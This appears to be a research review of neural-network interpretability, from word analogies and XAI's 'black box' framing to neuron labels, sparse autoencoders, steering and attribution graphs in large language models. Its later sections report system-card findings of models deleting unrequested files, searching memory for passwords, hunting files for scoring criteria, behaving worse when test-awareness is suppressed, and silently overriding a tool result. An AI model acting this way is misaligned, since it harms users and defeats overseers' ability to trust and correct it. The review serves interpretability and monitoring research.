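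Allen and Hospedales proposed an explanation based on paraphrase, where two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to surround them. They proved that "king" − "man" + "woman" lands near "queen", apart from explicit error terms, when the pair "king" and "woman" paraphrases the pair "man" and "queen". They considered earlier explanations inadequate because these relied on assumptions that fail in practice, such as words being equally frequent.

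In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) tested the proposal on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. They found moderate support for the link between vectors and PMI, with an average correlation of 0.64 between the actual vectors and those calculated from PMI, but not for the paraphrases. Only 16% of the word pairs that the BATS analogies require, such as "king" and "woman", occurred together in a five-word window. For each pair that did, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how closely they paraphrased it. The pair that the theory predicts should have ranked near the top, but its average rank was between about 700,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation.

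Allen and Hospedales assumed a collection of text large enough for all the relevant words to occur together, so the 16% alone does not refute them. But vectors trained on this small collection, with the same five-word window, solved analogies about as well as expected, so whatever makes the arithmetic work must already be present in that text.

The matching ratios may explain why inflection does best. Going from "jump" to "jumped" probably changes the frequency of neighbors such as "yesterday" and "will" in much the same way as going from "walk" to "walked", because tense affects them whatever the verb. Going from "France" to "Paris" or from "China" to "Beijing" changes the neighbors in ways that depend on the country and city. This would account for the order of the four types in the pairing scores, but none of these studies tested it.

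## Why did explainable AI go on calling deep networks black boxes?

By the end of 2017, researchers had counted the object detectors in image classifiers and reported a sentiment neuron and a cell that tracked quotation marks. Explainable AI (XAI), the field that aims to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, still described deep networks as black boxes. Several of the field's main texts cite these findings, but most of those texts use "black box" for a complaint that finding a few interpretable units does not resolve.

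### What the main texts said

The field called explainable AI (XAI) is younger than many of the findings. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys and traced the abbreviation to a 2004 paper. Citing Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, they credit its popularity to a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which invited proposals in August 2016. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found two works from 2017, 22 from 2018, and rapid growth after that. The new field took the complaint that neural networks are black boxes from earlier critics such as Craven and Shavlik.

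*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) explains why people call deep networks black boxes. With a decision tree, anyone can find the reason for a decision by following the steps that led to it. A deep network may have millions of parameters, and its behavior depends on the type of unit, the pattern of connections and the training procedure, so nobody can predict the combined result. The paper adds that researchers had begun to work on the problem, and it lists *Feature Visualization* among the responses.

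Guidotti and colleagues define black boxes by their hidden logic, but in their formal treatment a model is a black box if people cannot understand its reasoning and its output gives no clue to why the model produced it. They give one sentence to the sentiment neuron and another to Zeiler and Fergus, both in a subsection for methods that fit nowhere else. They cite Szegedy and colleagues for adversarial examples but not for the claim about units and directions, and they do not cite *Network Dissection*, published the year before.

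*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) is the best evidence that calling deep networks black boxes did not mean denying that interpretable units had been found in them. Its introduction uses the term "black-box" for algorithms and models, yet a later section presents *Network Dissection*, which David Bau led, as a way to measure what single units detect. Gilpin and colleagues see the amount of calculation as the basic difficulty in explaining a network. ResNet has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture.

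Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a proprietary one. She puts deep networks in the first group. None of her 67 references is to the findings on interpretable units.

| Text from 2018 | Why a deep network is a black box | Examples of unit research cited |
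|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | People cannot understand the reasoning behind its output | The sentiment neuron; Zeiler and Fergus |
| Ras and colleagues | It has millions of parameters, and nobody can predict what training will produce | *Feature Visualization* |
| Gilpin and colleagues | It performs too many operations for anyone to follow | *Network Dissection*; Zeiler and Fergus |
| Rudin | It is too complicated for any human to comprehend | None |

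Writers on explainable AI broadly agreed, then, that deep networks are black boxes because they are too complicated to follow. The stronger complaint, that their parts have no meaning people can name, is much rarer. Schwalbe and Finzel come close to it when they write that black-box models have internal representations that are "not or hardly interpretable by humans." The findings about units are evidence against that claim, at least for layers in which many units match a concept.

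In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He pointed out that people use "interpretable" for several different properties, and that deep networks learn rich representations that researchers can visualize.

### Reasons for a single decision

XAI authors most readily cited COMPAS, the risk score used in US courts. Guidotti and colleagues and Gilpin and colleagues both describe it early on as a reason to demand explanations. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS, and it is not a product of machine learning. It has no hidden units to inspect, so discoveries inside image classifiers could not have helped a defendant challenge a score.

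European law pushed in the same direction. The General Data Protection Regulation, which became enforceable in May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. As Ras and colleagues note, it also requires the information to be concise and in plain language. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what counted against the application. Knowing that unit 260 responds to missed payments would not tell them whether missed payments affected their own application.

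Gilpin and colleagues compare asking why a particular input led to a particular output to tracing a single run of a computer program. They compare asking what information the network contains to examining the program's data structures. Most research on units answers the second question, while a person affected by a decision is asking the first.

It is possible to answer the first question without opening the network. LIME, a method from 2016 that Guidotti and colleagues and Gilpin and colleagues both describe, makes many altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. For a picture divided into regions, let z_i be 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME chooses the weights w that minimize

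Σ_z π(z) [ f(z) − (w₀ + Σ_i w_i z_i) ]²

Here f(z) is the network's output for the altered picture, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. As an invented example, suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a bedroom. The probability falls to 0.3 with the bed hidden and 0.8 with the lamp hidden, and stays at 0.9 with the window hidden. The fitted model is 0.2 + 0.6 × bed + 0.1 × lamp + 0 × window, so the label depends mainly on the bed. The method explains one decision, and it would work equally well if f were a decision tree or a secret formula.

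But this difference in purpose does not fully explain why XAI authors made so little use of the unit findings. Ras and colleagues observed that experts' need to analyze and debug their own networks had driven the growth of explanation methods, and that methods for lay users were missing. They distinguish six kinds of user and say that engineers want explanations of how the network functions. An engineer who is debugging a network has good reason to care about what its units detect.

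Units can also help explain single decisions, as they did for the ski resort that an attack made a classifier label as a bedroom. Gilpin and colleagues describe a similar use for concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer that match human concepts, much like the combinations of units in *Net2Vec*. To test such vectors, researchers trained several versions of a network on pictures with the class name printed over them, and varied how reliable that name was from version to version. If the direction for "text" is informative, it should be active in the networks that depend on the printed name and inactive in those that do not. An auditor could use a similar test to look for a forbidden influence, such as race.

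DARPA's programme also allowed for this kind of work. Schwalbe and Finzel report that it had three strategies: building interpretable models, inferring a simpler model from a black box's inputs and outputs, and "deep explanation", meant to extract the concepts a deep network had learned. However, the methods they name as the most prominent in deep learning (LIME, LRP and Grad-CAM) all explain single outputs.

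### One technique among many

The surveys present the unit findings as examples of a technique, not as results about networks. Guidotti and colleagues sort 55 papers by the problem each addresses. Only three explain a network through the activations of its units, and one of those is the sentiment-neuron paper. A survey organized this way lists inspecting neurons as one method alongside extracting rules or fitting a decision tree, without considering whether the results should change how its introduction describes networks.

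The scoring system of the field also favored other methods. Guidotti and colleagues evaluate an explanation of a model partly by its fidelity:

fidelity = (inputs on which the explanation and the black box agree) / (all inputs)

An explanation has a fidelity only if it makes predictions that can be compared with the network's. For example, a set of extracted rules can be run on 10,000 loan applications and its decisions checked against the network's. The label "lamp" on unit 42 doesn't predict what the network will output, so it has no fidelity in this sense, however accurate it is. Guidotti and colleagues therefore classed this kind of work as "inspection", which produces a picture or text about how the model behaves.

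Gilpin and colleagues noticed the imbalance at the time. They divided explanations into those of a network's processing, those of its representations, and networks built to explain themselves. Work on representations was the sparsest, and they believed this was "largely due to the fact that it is difficult to evaluate". They wrote that testing explanations on users is not always appropriate for such work, and that it is hard to show that adding or removing a representation improves performance. This is the most direct statement from the period about why XAI paid less attention to the inside of networks, and the group included a leading researcher on units. But it is an opinion, and they gave no figures to support it. Their table lists three kinds of work on representations and four in each of the other categories, so the imbalance must lie in the number of papers of each kind.

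The findings did not answer the complaint about complexity because they covered few units, leaving most of the ten billion operations in a ResNet unexplained. Researchers had also often picked those units by hand, but there is little sign that doubts about selection led XAI authors to dismiss the findings. Neither Guidotti and colleagues nor Gilpin and colleagues mention limited coverage or hand-picking where they discuss single units, and *Network Dissection* had already scored every unit in a layer.

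### Doubts about pictures as explanations

In computer vision, the usual explanation was a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. The simplest version takes the score s_c that the network gives to class c and calculates how strongly it depends on each pixel x_p:

M_p = |∂s_c / ∂x_p|

The map is brightest where a small change in a pixel would change the score most. Other versions cover parts of the picture, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their gray square, or combine these gradients with the activations inside the network.

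Rudin objected that a saliency map shows where the relevant information is but not how the network uses it. In her example, a photograph of a Siberian husky gives essentially the same map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", because the maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the class. Publishing only the map for the correct class therefore makes the method look more informative than it is, and the maps could be identical even for a network that was always wrong.

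In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the learned behavior ought to change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from the popular method guided backpropagation stayed much the same after the upper layers had become random. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, and some methods again gave similar maps. These methods were picking out edges in the picture, which people had mistaken for an explanation of the network.

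The weight-randomization test is strong evidence against the saliency methods that failed it, but it is a weak reason for ignoring interpretable units, because a saliency map and a unit label are different claims. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers would change its units' *Network Dissection* scores. Feature visualization was the visual evidence most open to similar doubts, but the studies that showed its weaknesses in human tests date from 2020 and later, so they cannot explain what XAI authors wrote in 2018.

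Doubts about saliency maps affected how researchers studying units described their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report, based on Olah's later recollection, that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which were meeting growing skepticism at the time. On their account, interpretability in machine learning around 2020 mostly meant saliency maps for image classifiers. If so, a reader who had lost faith in saliency maps might well have concluded that nobody could see inside a network, although Saphra and Wiegreffe offer no survey showing how many people did.

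### Rudin's alternative

Under Rudin's main argument, the unit findings are almost irrelevant to high-stakes decisions, because nobody needs to understand a complicated model when a simple one predicts as well.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that imitates most of a black box's behavior. It cannot match the black box completely, because then nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. It can also agree for the wrong reason. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An imitation that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. A defendant would then be told that the model predicted his rearrest because he is Black, although the model never used his race. Rudin thinks ProPublica's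 journalists made this kind of mistake when they fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

Rudin also rejected the assumption that simple models must be less accurate. DARPA's call for proposals illustrated this supposed trade-off with a chart, but she pointed out that the chart used no data and had no units on its axes. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the model helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by more than 1%. At a 2018 competition on credit scoring, the organizers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well as the black boxes, and one of them won a prize.

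Cynthia Rudin's best-known example replaces COMPAS with a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the items, about 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one error.

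An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimizing

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin expects simple, accurate models to exist in many fields. She says that many different models often fit the data about equally well, and that such a large set probably includes a simple one.

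Her case is strong for tables of meaningful facts such as age and prior offenses. The units in this report come from networks that process pixels, characters and words, where no list of three rules would work. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. Her answer for images is a network with an added "prototype" layer, which stores parts of training pictures, such as the head of a blue jay, and scores a new picture by its resemblance to them:

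score(c) = Σ_j w_cj · s_j

Here s_j is the similarity between some part of the picture and prototype j, and w_cj is the weight of that prototype for class c. If a bird's head, throat and feathers have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to three sparrow prototypes, each with a weight of 1, the score for "sparrow" is 2.2. If the similarities to the blue jay prototypes add up to only 0.6, the network answers "sparrow". The network calculates its answer from these similarities, so no separate model has to imitate the calculation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they came from.

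However, the prototype layer sits at the end of an ordinary deep network, and the layers below it calculate the similarities. To find out whether two heads count as similar because of their shape, their color or the background behind them, one has to study those layers. Research on units does this, so the two approaches would complement each other.

Rudin's objection to explanations applies only partly to unit labels, because naming a unit does not create a second model that can reach the right answer by a different route. But a label is still a simplified description, and it can be inaccurate in the same way, especially for units that barely pass *Network Dissection*'s threshold. Rudin also grants, in an appendix, that if a complicated model is not secret, people at least know its form and could try to analyze its parts. The researchers studying units were doing this, but she did not mention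 them.

### Separate research communities

Guidotti and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the machine learning community mostly describes how black boxes work, while the data mining community is more interested in explaining decisions, even without understanding the system in detail. This is the best evidence from the time that separate communities played a part, because it matches the two kinds of question that Gilpin and colleagues distinguished.

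Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a different division, between two groups that both look inside networks. One grew out of language-processing research and includes work that followed the sentiment neuron, such as the number units of Lakretz and colleagues. The other began with the Circuits project in computer vision and moved to language models in 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer group often rediscovered methods and findings the older group already had, and popular guides to the newer field tend to start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. Because this division opened after 2020, it cannot explain what XAI authors wrote before then.

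Saphra and Wiegreffe provide some evidence about the earlier years. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the language-processing conferences. Findings about text networks may therefore have reached fewer machine learning researchers than findings about image networks. From 2018, researchers who studied language networks had their own annual workshop, BlackBoxNLP, which quickly became one of the most popular at its host conferences. Because these researchers used the phrase while looking inside networks, it is hard to read "black box" as a denial that anyone could find anything there.

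Separation between the groups can explain some omissions, such as the absence of *Network Dissection* from Guidotti's references, but they knew some of each other's work. Guidotti and colleagues knew the sentiment neuron, Ras and colleagues knew *Feature Visualization*, and Bau was writing an XAI survey. Barez and colleagues also describe the early work on language and on images as separate lines of research that often addressed related questions with similar methods and later converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They extend that label back to Hinton's family-tree network and Karpathy's cells. This account helps trace where the ideas came from, but it makes the early findings look more like a single body of evidence than they were when XAI authors had to assess them.

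### The phrase in 2025 and 2026

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka still open their survey with the "black box nature of deep neural networks", although the survey is about methods for looking inside them. They treat mechanistic interpretability as a branch of XAI and classify it as post-hoc, meaning applied after training, and specific to one type of model. They write that it developed separately from other interpretability research and that much of its early work appeared on blogs and forums.

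Their counts show how small mechanistic interpretability looked in academic databases. Works on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024, while a search that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning" found 23 works in 2024. The second figure is certainly too low, because databases do not index blog posts and many researchers who study the inside of networks do not use the term. Still, someone who learned about the field from journals would have found far more work on other kinds of interpretability.

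Researchers who studied units never claimed to have fully explained deep networks. Olah wrote in the Circuits period that nobody understood any non-trivial network. Barez and colleagues, more than twenty specialists including Saphra, begin their 2026 survey similarly, writing that "we do not understand how they work or reliably control what they do." They trace this to the freedom that training leaves to the network, as does *Solving the Black Box Problem*.

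A few pages later, the same survey credits Karpathy and others with showing that interpretable structure can emerge in networks without anyone training for it. Barez and colleagues see no conflict between the two statements, because by understanding they mean being able to evaluate, predict and control what a system does, including in unfamiliar situations. By that standard, a network with 300 labeled units is still poorly understood if nobody can say how it will respond to an unusual input. Barez and colleagues also describe a growing gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and say it is unclear whether current methods for studying a network's internals can catch the dangerous failures that behavioral tests miss.

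## Which methods still work on large language models?

Researchers have adapted most of the older methods to large language models. These models have too many neurons for a small team to inspect one by one, as was possible with image classifiers. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and its successors have far more. Language models now label units, which people used to do by hand. Researchers add a direction to the activations where they once fixed a single unit, and they trace one output at a time instead of reading weights that hold for every input. Generating the input that most strongly activates a unit has transferred poorly to text. Much of this work replaces neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, and researchers disagree about how far to trust these features.

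### Labels written by another model

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Like the work of Karpathy and Zhou, the method starts from the inputs that activate a unit most. In the first step, a model called the explainer receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the neuron's activation on each, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024).

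To score the label, a second model reads only the label and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a_t and the predictions p_t over all tokens t:

r = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √[ Σ_t (a_t − ā)² · Σ_t (p_t − p̄)² ]

Here ā and p̄ are the average activation and the average prediction. Suppose a neuron's activations on "My dog chased a cat" are 0, 8, 0, 0, 0. The label "dogs" gives the predictions 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, which score 1 because correlation ignores the difference in scale. The label "animals" gives 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, which score 0.61. Like IoU in *Network Dissection*, the score penalizes labels that are too broad.

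GPT-4 wrote labels that scored at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, that people wrote better ones, and that the technique worked less well on larger models. *Network Dissection* had matched a much larger share of an image classifier's units to a concept, but its threshold was far easier to pass.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL labels by checking whether each neuron is active on all the texts that refer to the labeled concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal effect that the labels implied.

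One reason for poor scores is that a single label cannot describe a polysemantic neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to list every plausible trigger for a neuron, split the list into separate conditions and group similar ones. Another model then rewrites the label for each group several times, checking it against the neuron's activations. Neurons in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B had 4.5 to 5.5 groups on average, depending on the layer, while neurons in two smaller models had 2.2 to 2.5. The final labels scored between 0.39 and 0.66, and the rewriting accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of that. The first model is instructed to keep every plausible trigger, which may inflate the number of groups. Each label also has to predict the neuron's activations only on its own group of texts, which is easier than predicting them on all texts.

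EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Because labeling is now so much cheaper, much of the recent dispute is about whether the labels' scores are meaningful.

### What a label's score measures

Predicting an activation for every token is slow, so researchers also use two simpler tests. In detection, a model reads a label and a passage and judges whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages the model accepts and the share of other passages it rejects. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

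A good fuzzing score is not always evidence for the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed this with 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The site had cut most of the activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. A rule that never reads the label and accepts a passage whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. The stored runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code. With random marks on the non-activating passages, the rule's score fell to 0.880. Another rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on their reconstructed positions, scored 0.969.

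The scoring models may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely agreed with the ninth-token rule in the few cases where it was wrong. Chen also scored labels on passages cut at random places, which removes the clue. A commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it was given the right label and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label. For an open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The labels therefore contain real information, but much less than a fuzzing score of 0.84 suggests.

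van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores are repeatable. They scored about 250 features per experiment while changing one part of the procedure at a time, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

A value near 1 means that a feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means that the score depends on the procedure. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, a small open model.

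| What changed | Predicting activations | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The random choice of example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a label hardly changed the first two scores, so they depend on its meaning. Choosing different example passages changed them a great deal. The ten highest-scoring features under one random choice of passages did not reliably overlap with the ten under another, though the average over all features was fairly stable. Some features may respond only to certain kinds of text, which would explain part of the first row, but scores also disagreed between two similar collections of web pages. Picking out one feature for its high score therefore relies on the least repeatable part of the method.

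### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a neuron responds to five unrelated things, no label can accurately describe it as a single concept. Sparse autoencoders became popular because they replace the neurons with new units, chosen so that few are active at once. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had applied them to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the standard form. For a layer's activations x, the autoencoder first calculates how active each feature i is, then rebuilds the activations from the features:

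f_i(x) = ReLU( w_i · (x − b) + c_i )

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The second equation is the weighted sum of learned directions d_i that Gorton used to find curve detectors. In the first, w_i determines what the feature detects, and b and c_i are constants. There are many more features than entries in x. In its original form, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

with every d_i held at length 1. Without that condition, training could evade the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features.

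The earlier example of superposition shows how the penalty separates concepts. Two units represent a poodle as (1, 0), a husky as (0, 1) and a car as (1, 1). An autoencoder with a direction for each can rebuild the car's activations exactly, either with the poodle and husky features at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ, or with the car feature alone at strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favors the car feature because its penalty is lower.

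The penalty makes every active feature a little too weak. For the car, the best strength is √2 − λ/2 instead of √2. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty, keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and set the rest to zero. Most of the autoencoders that van der Ben and colleagues tested kept an average of 160 active features per token.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on identical data learned different features when only the random starting weights changed. If an autoencoder recovered the features a model uses, training it again should give the same ones. Each set of features may still describe the activations usefully, but a feature that appears in only one training run is weak evidence that the model itself uses it.

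If autoencoder features isolate concepts, they should also help people detect those concepts in a model's activations. The obvious alternative is a classifier trained directly on the activations, like the one Dalvi and colleagues used. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons, and van der Ben and colleagues summarize the evidence as showing that autoencoders do not consistently outperform simpler baselines. This matters most when people already know which concept they want to detect, because a classifier needs labeled examples of it. An autoencoder can still suggest concepts that nobody had thought to label.

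Zhang and Wang calculated each feature's share of the total activity on an input, f_i(x) / Σ_j f_j(x), in hundreds of autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 features. The ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity, and for more than 30% in some autoencoders. The features with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. Averaging over all features obscures this pattern because a rare, easily interpreted feature counts as much as one that is active on nearly every token. Autoencoders with fewer active features also tended to concentrate more of the activity in a few of them, so a stricter limit on the number of active features may not produce finer concepts.

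The scoring methods can also give high scores to features that reflect nothing the model has learned. Chen cites a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders did well on such measures even when the underlying transformer had random weights. Some older saliency maps failed a similar check.

### Reading tokens from the weights

Feature visualization changes its input in small steps, which text does not allow, because moving the vector for "dog" slightly toward the vector for "cat" does not produce another word. The optimized vector may strongly activate a feature without matching any real text, and replacing it with the nearest word can lose the effect.

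For a single token, however, no search is needed. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's detecting vector by the model's vector for every token in the vocabulary:

score of token v = w_i · e_v

Here e_v is the vector that represents token v when it enters the model. The tokens with the highest scores should activate the feature most. The method ignores what earlier layers do to the token, so it should work best near the input. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the first layers had a coherent set of top tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the network.

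The same calculation with d_i and the model's output vectors shows which next tokens a feature promotes. In Llama, the share of features with a coherent set of promoted tokens rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. In two versions of Google's Gemma 2, the share averaged about a quarter across all layers. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting features, but the pattern across layers changed little when they moved the cutoffs.

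They checked the predictions by ablation. In each layer they tested, they took 100 of these features, set each to zero on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the model's score for that feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer, this had a larger effect than removing an equally strong feature without coherent tokens. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. A change of 0.8 changes the token's odds by a factor of about 2.2 if the other scores stay the same. So the output vectors can predict part of what a feature does, while a label from activating texts describes when it is active. The effects are probably smaller in ordinary use, because each feature was tested on the text that activated it most.

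Language models can also write test inputs for a feature. OpenAI raised the scores of its neuron labels by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to each label, then revising the label based on how the neuron responded. Because this method starts from the label, whereas feature visualization starts from the unit, it is unlikely to reveal triggers unrelated to the label.

### From fixing a unit to steering

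When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at 1, they were adding a direction to the activations. Changing unit k from x_k to v is the same as adding (v − x_k) times that unit's own direction. Steering allows any direction:

h → h + α‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the list of activations at one position in the text, v is the chosen direction, and α sets the size of the change. With α = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as h.

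The direction can be the d_i of a sparse autoencoder feature, or it can come from comparing prompts. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept of interest, then subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender direction similarly, by combining ten word pairs.

Developers now use steering on their largest models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes tests of the model, reports steering experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced the model's deliberation and increased destructive actions. Steering toward frustration or paranoia, or toward traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effect.

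Some features had effects that their labels would not suggest. Strongly amplifying a feature linked to a forbidden action often made the model refuse the action. In one case, amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" strongly suppressed the model's search of a computer's memory for passwords and keys. Anthropic's explanation is that these features can promote an action in some contexts and make its wrongness more salient in others. A label can therefore identify the right topic without predicting whether the feature will encourage or discourage the behavior.

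Steering can also make a safety test more realistic, since a model that recognizes the test may behave better than usual. When Anthropic subtracted directions related to being tested from the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behavior increased moderately, mostly through cooperation with misuse. Directions without any relevant meaning had smaller or insignificant effects, so the change was not simply due to disturbing the model. Anthropic limited the steering strength to about a tenth of the typical length of the activations, because larger changes produced degenerate outputs.

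### Attribution graphs

The Circuits team read the weights between units, which are the same for every input. Reading the weights is much harder in a transformer, because neurons are polysemantic and attention moves different information depending on the text. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, each of which explains one output on one prompt.

The method first builds a replacement model. Researchers train a sparse network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to produce the output of each perceptron from its input, and use it in place of the perceptron. They then keep the attention patterns fixed as they were on the prompt. With these fixed, the total input to a feature t is a plain sum:

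input to t = Σ_s a_s · w_st + error

Here a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s, w_st is the strength of its connection to t, and the error is whatever the replacement gets wrong. A feature with an activation of 5 and a connection of 0.8 contributes 4, and one with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2. Tracing the largest contributions backward from the output gives a graph of the main steps. The Circuits team used an early version of this idea when it calculated how much each earlier unit contributed to a curve detector.

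*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used the method to explain an error in Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem, before it used the tool. When it wrote the answer, it drew on both results but more strongly on its own. Researchers could test this explanation by changing the features involved, but it covers only one reply and doesn't show how often the model overrides its tools or whether it always does so in this way.

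### What Anthropic used on its models in 2026

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic calls attribution graphs, autoencoder features and models that describe activations "practical tools for investigating model behavior." For Mythos Preview, it trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and used it to search transcripts from training.

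The search began with features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and distress. The researchers flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation fell in the top 1% of a reference set. This cutoff flags some ordinary transcripts for every feature, so they used Claude to group the flagged transcripts and removed groups where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying cases. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a computer's files for the criteria that would decide its score. The search can find cases worth reading, but it does not show how many cases the features missed. The card for the later Claude Opus 4.7 describes similar monitoring.

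The newest method replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations allow the second copy to recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. But both copies first learn from summaries of the text that the model has read, and that stage alone already recovers 30% to 40%. A good part of what the explanations convey may therefore be the subject of the text, which people can see without any special method.

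The training objective does not require the explanations to be true, and they contain many false claims. An explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text itself, because claims about the model's intentions cannot be checked against the text.

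Two results make the method more credible. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In the second, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic, and the explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they found such examples.

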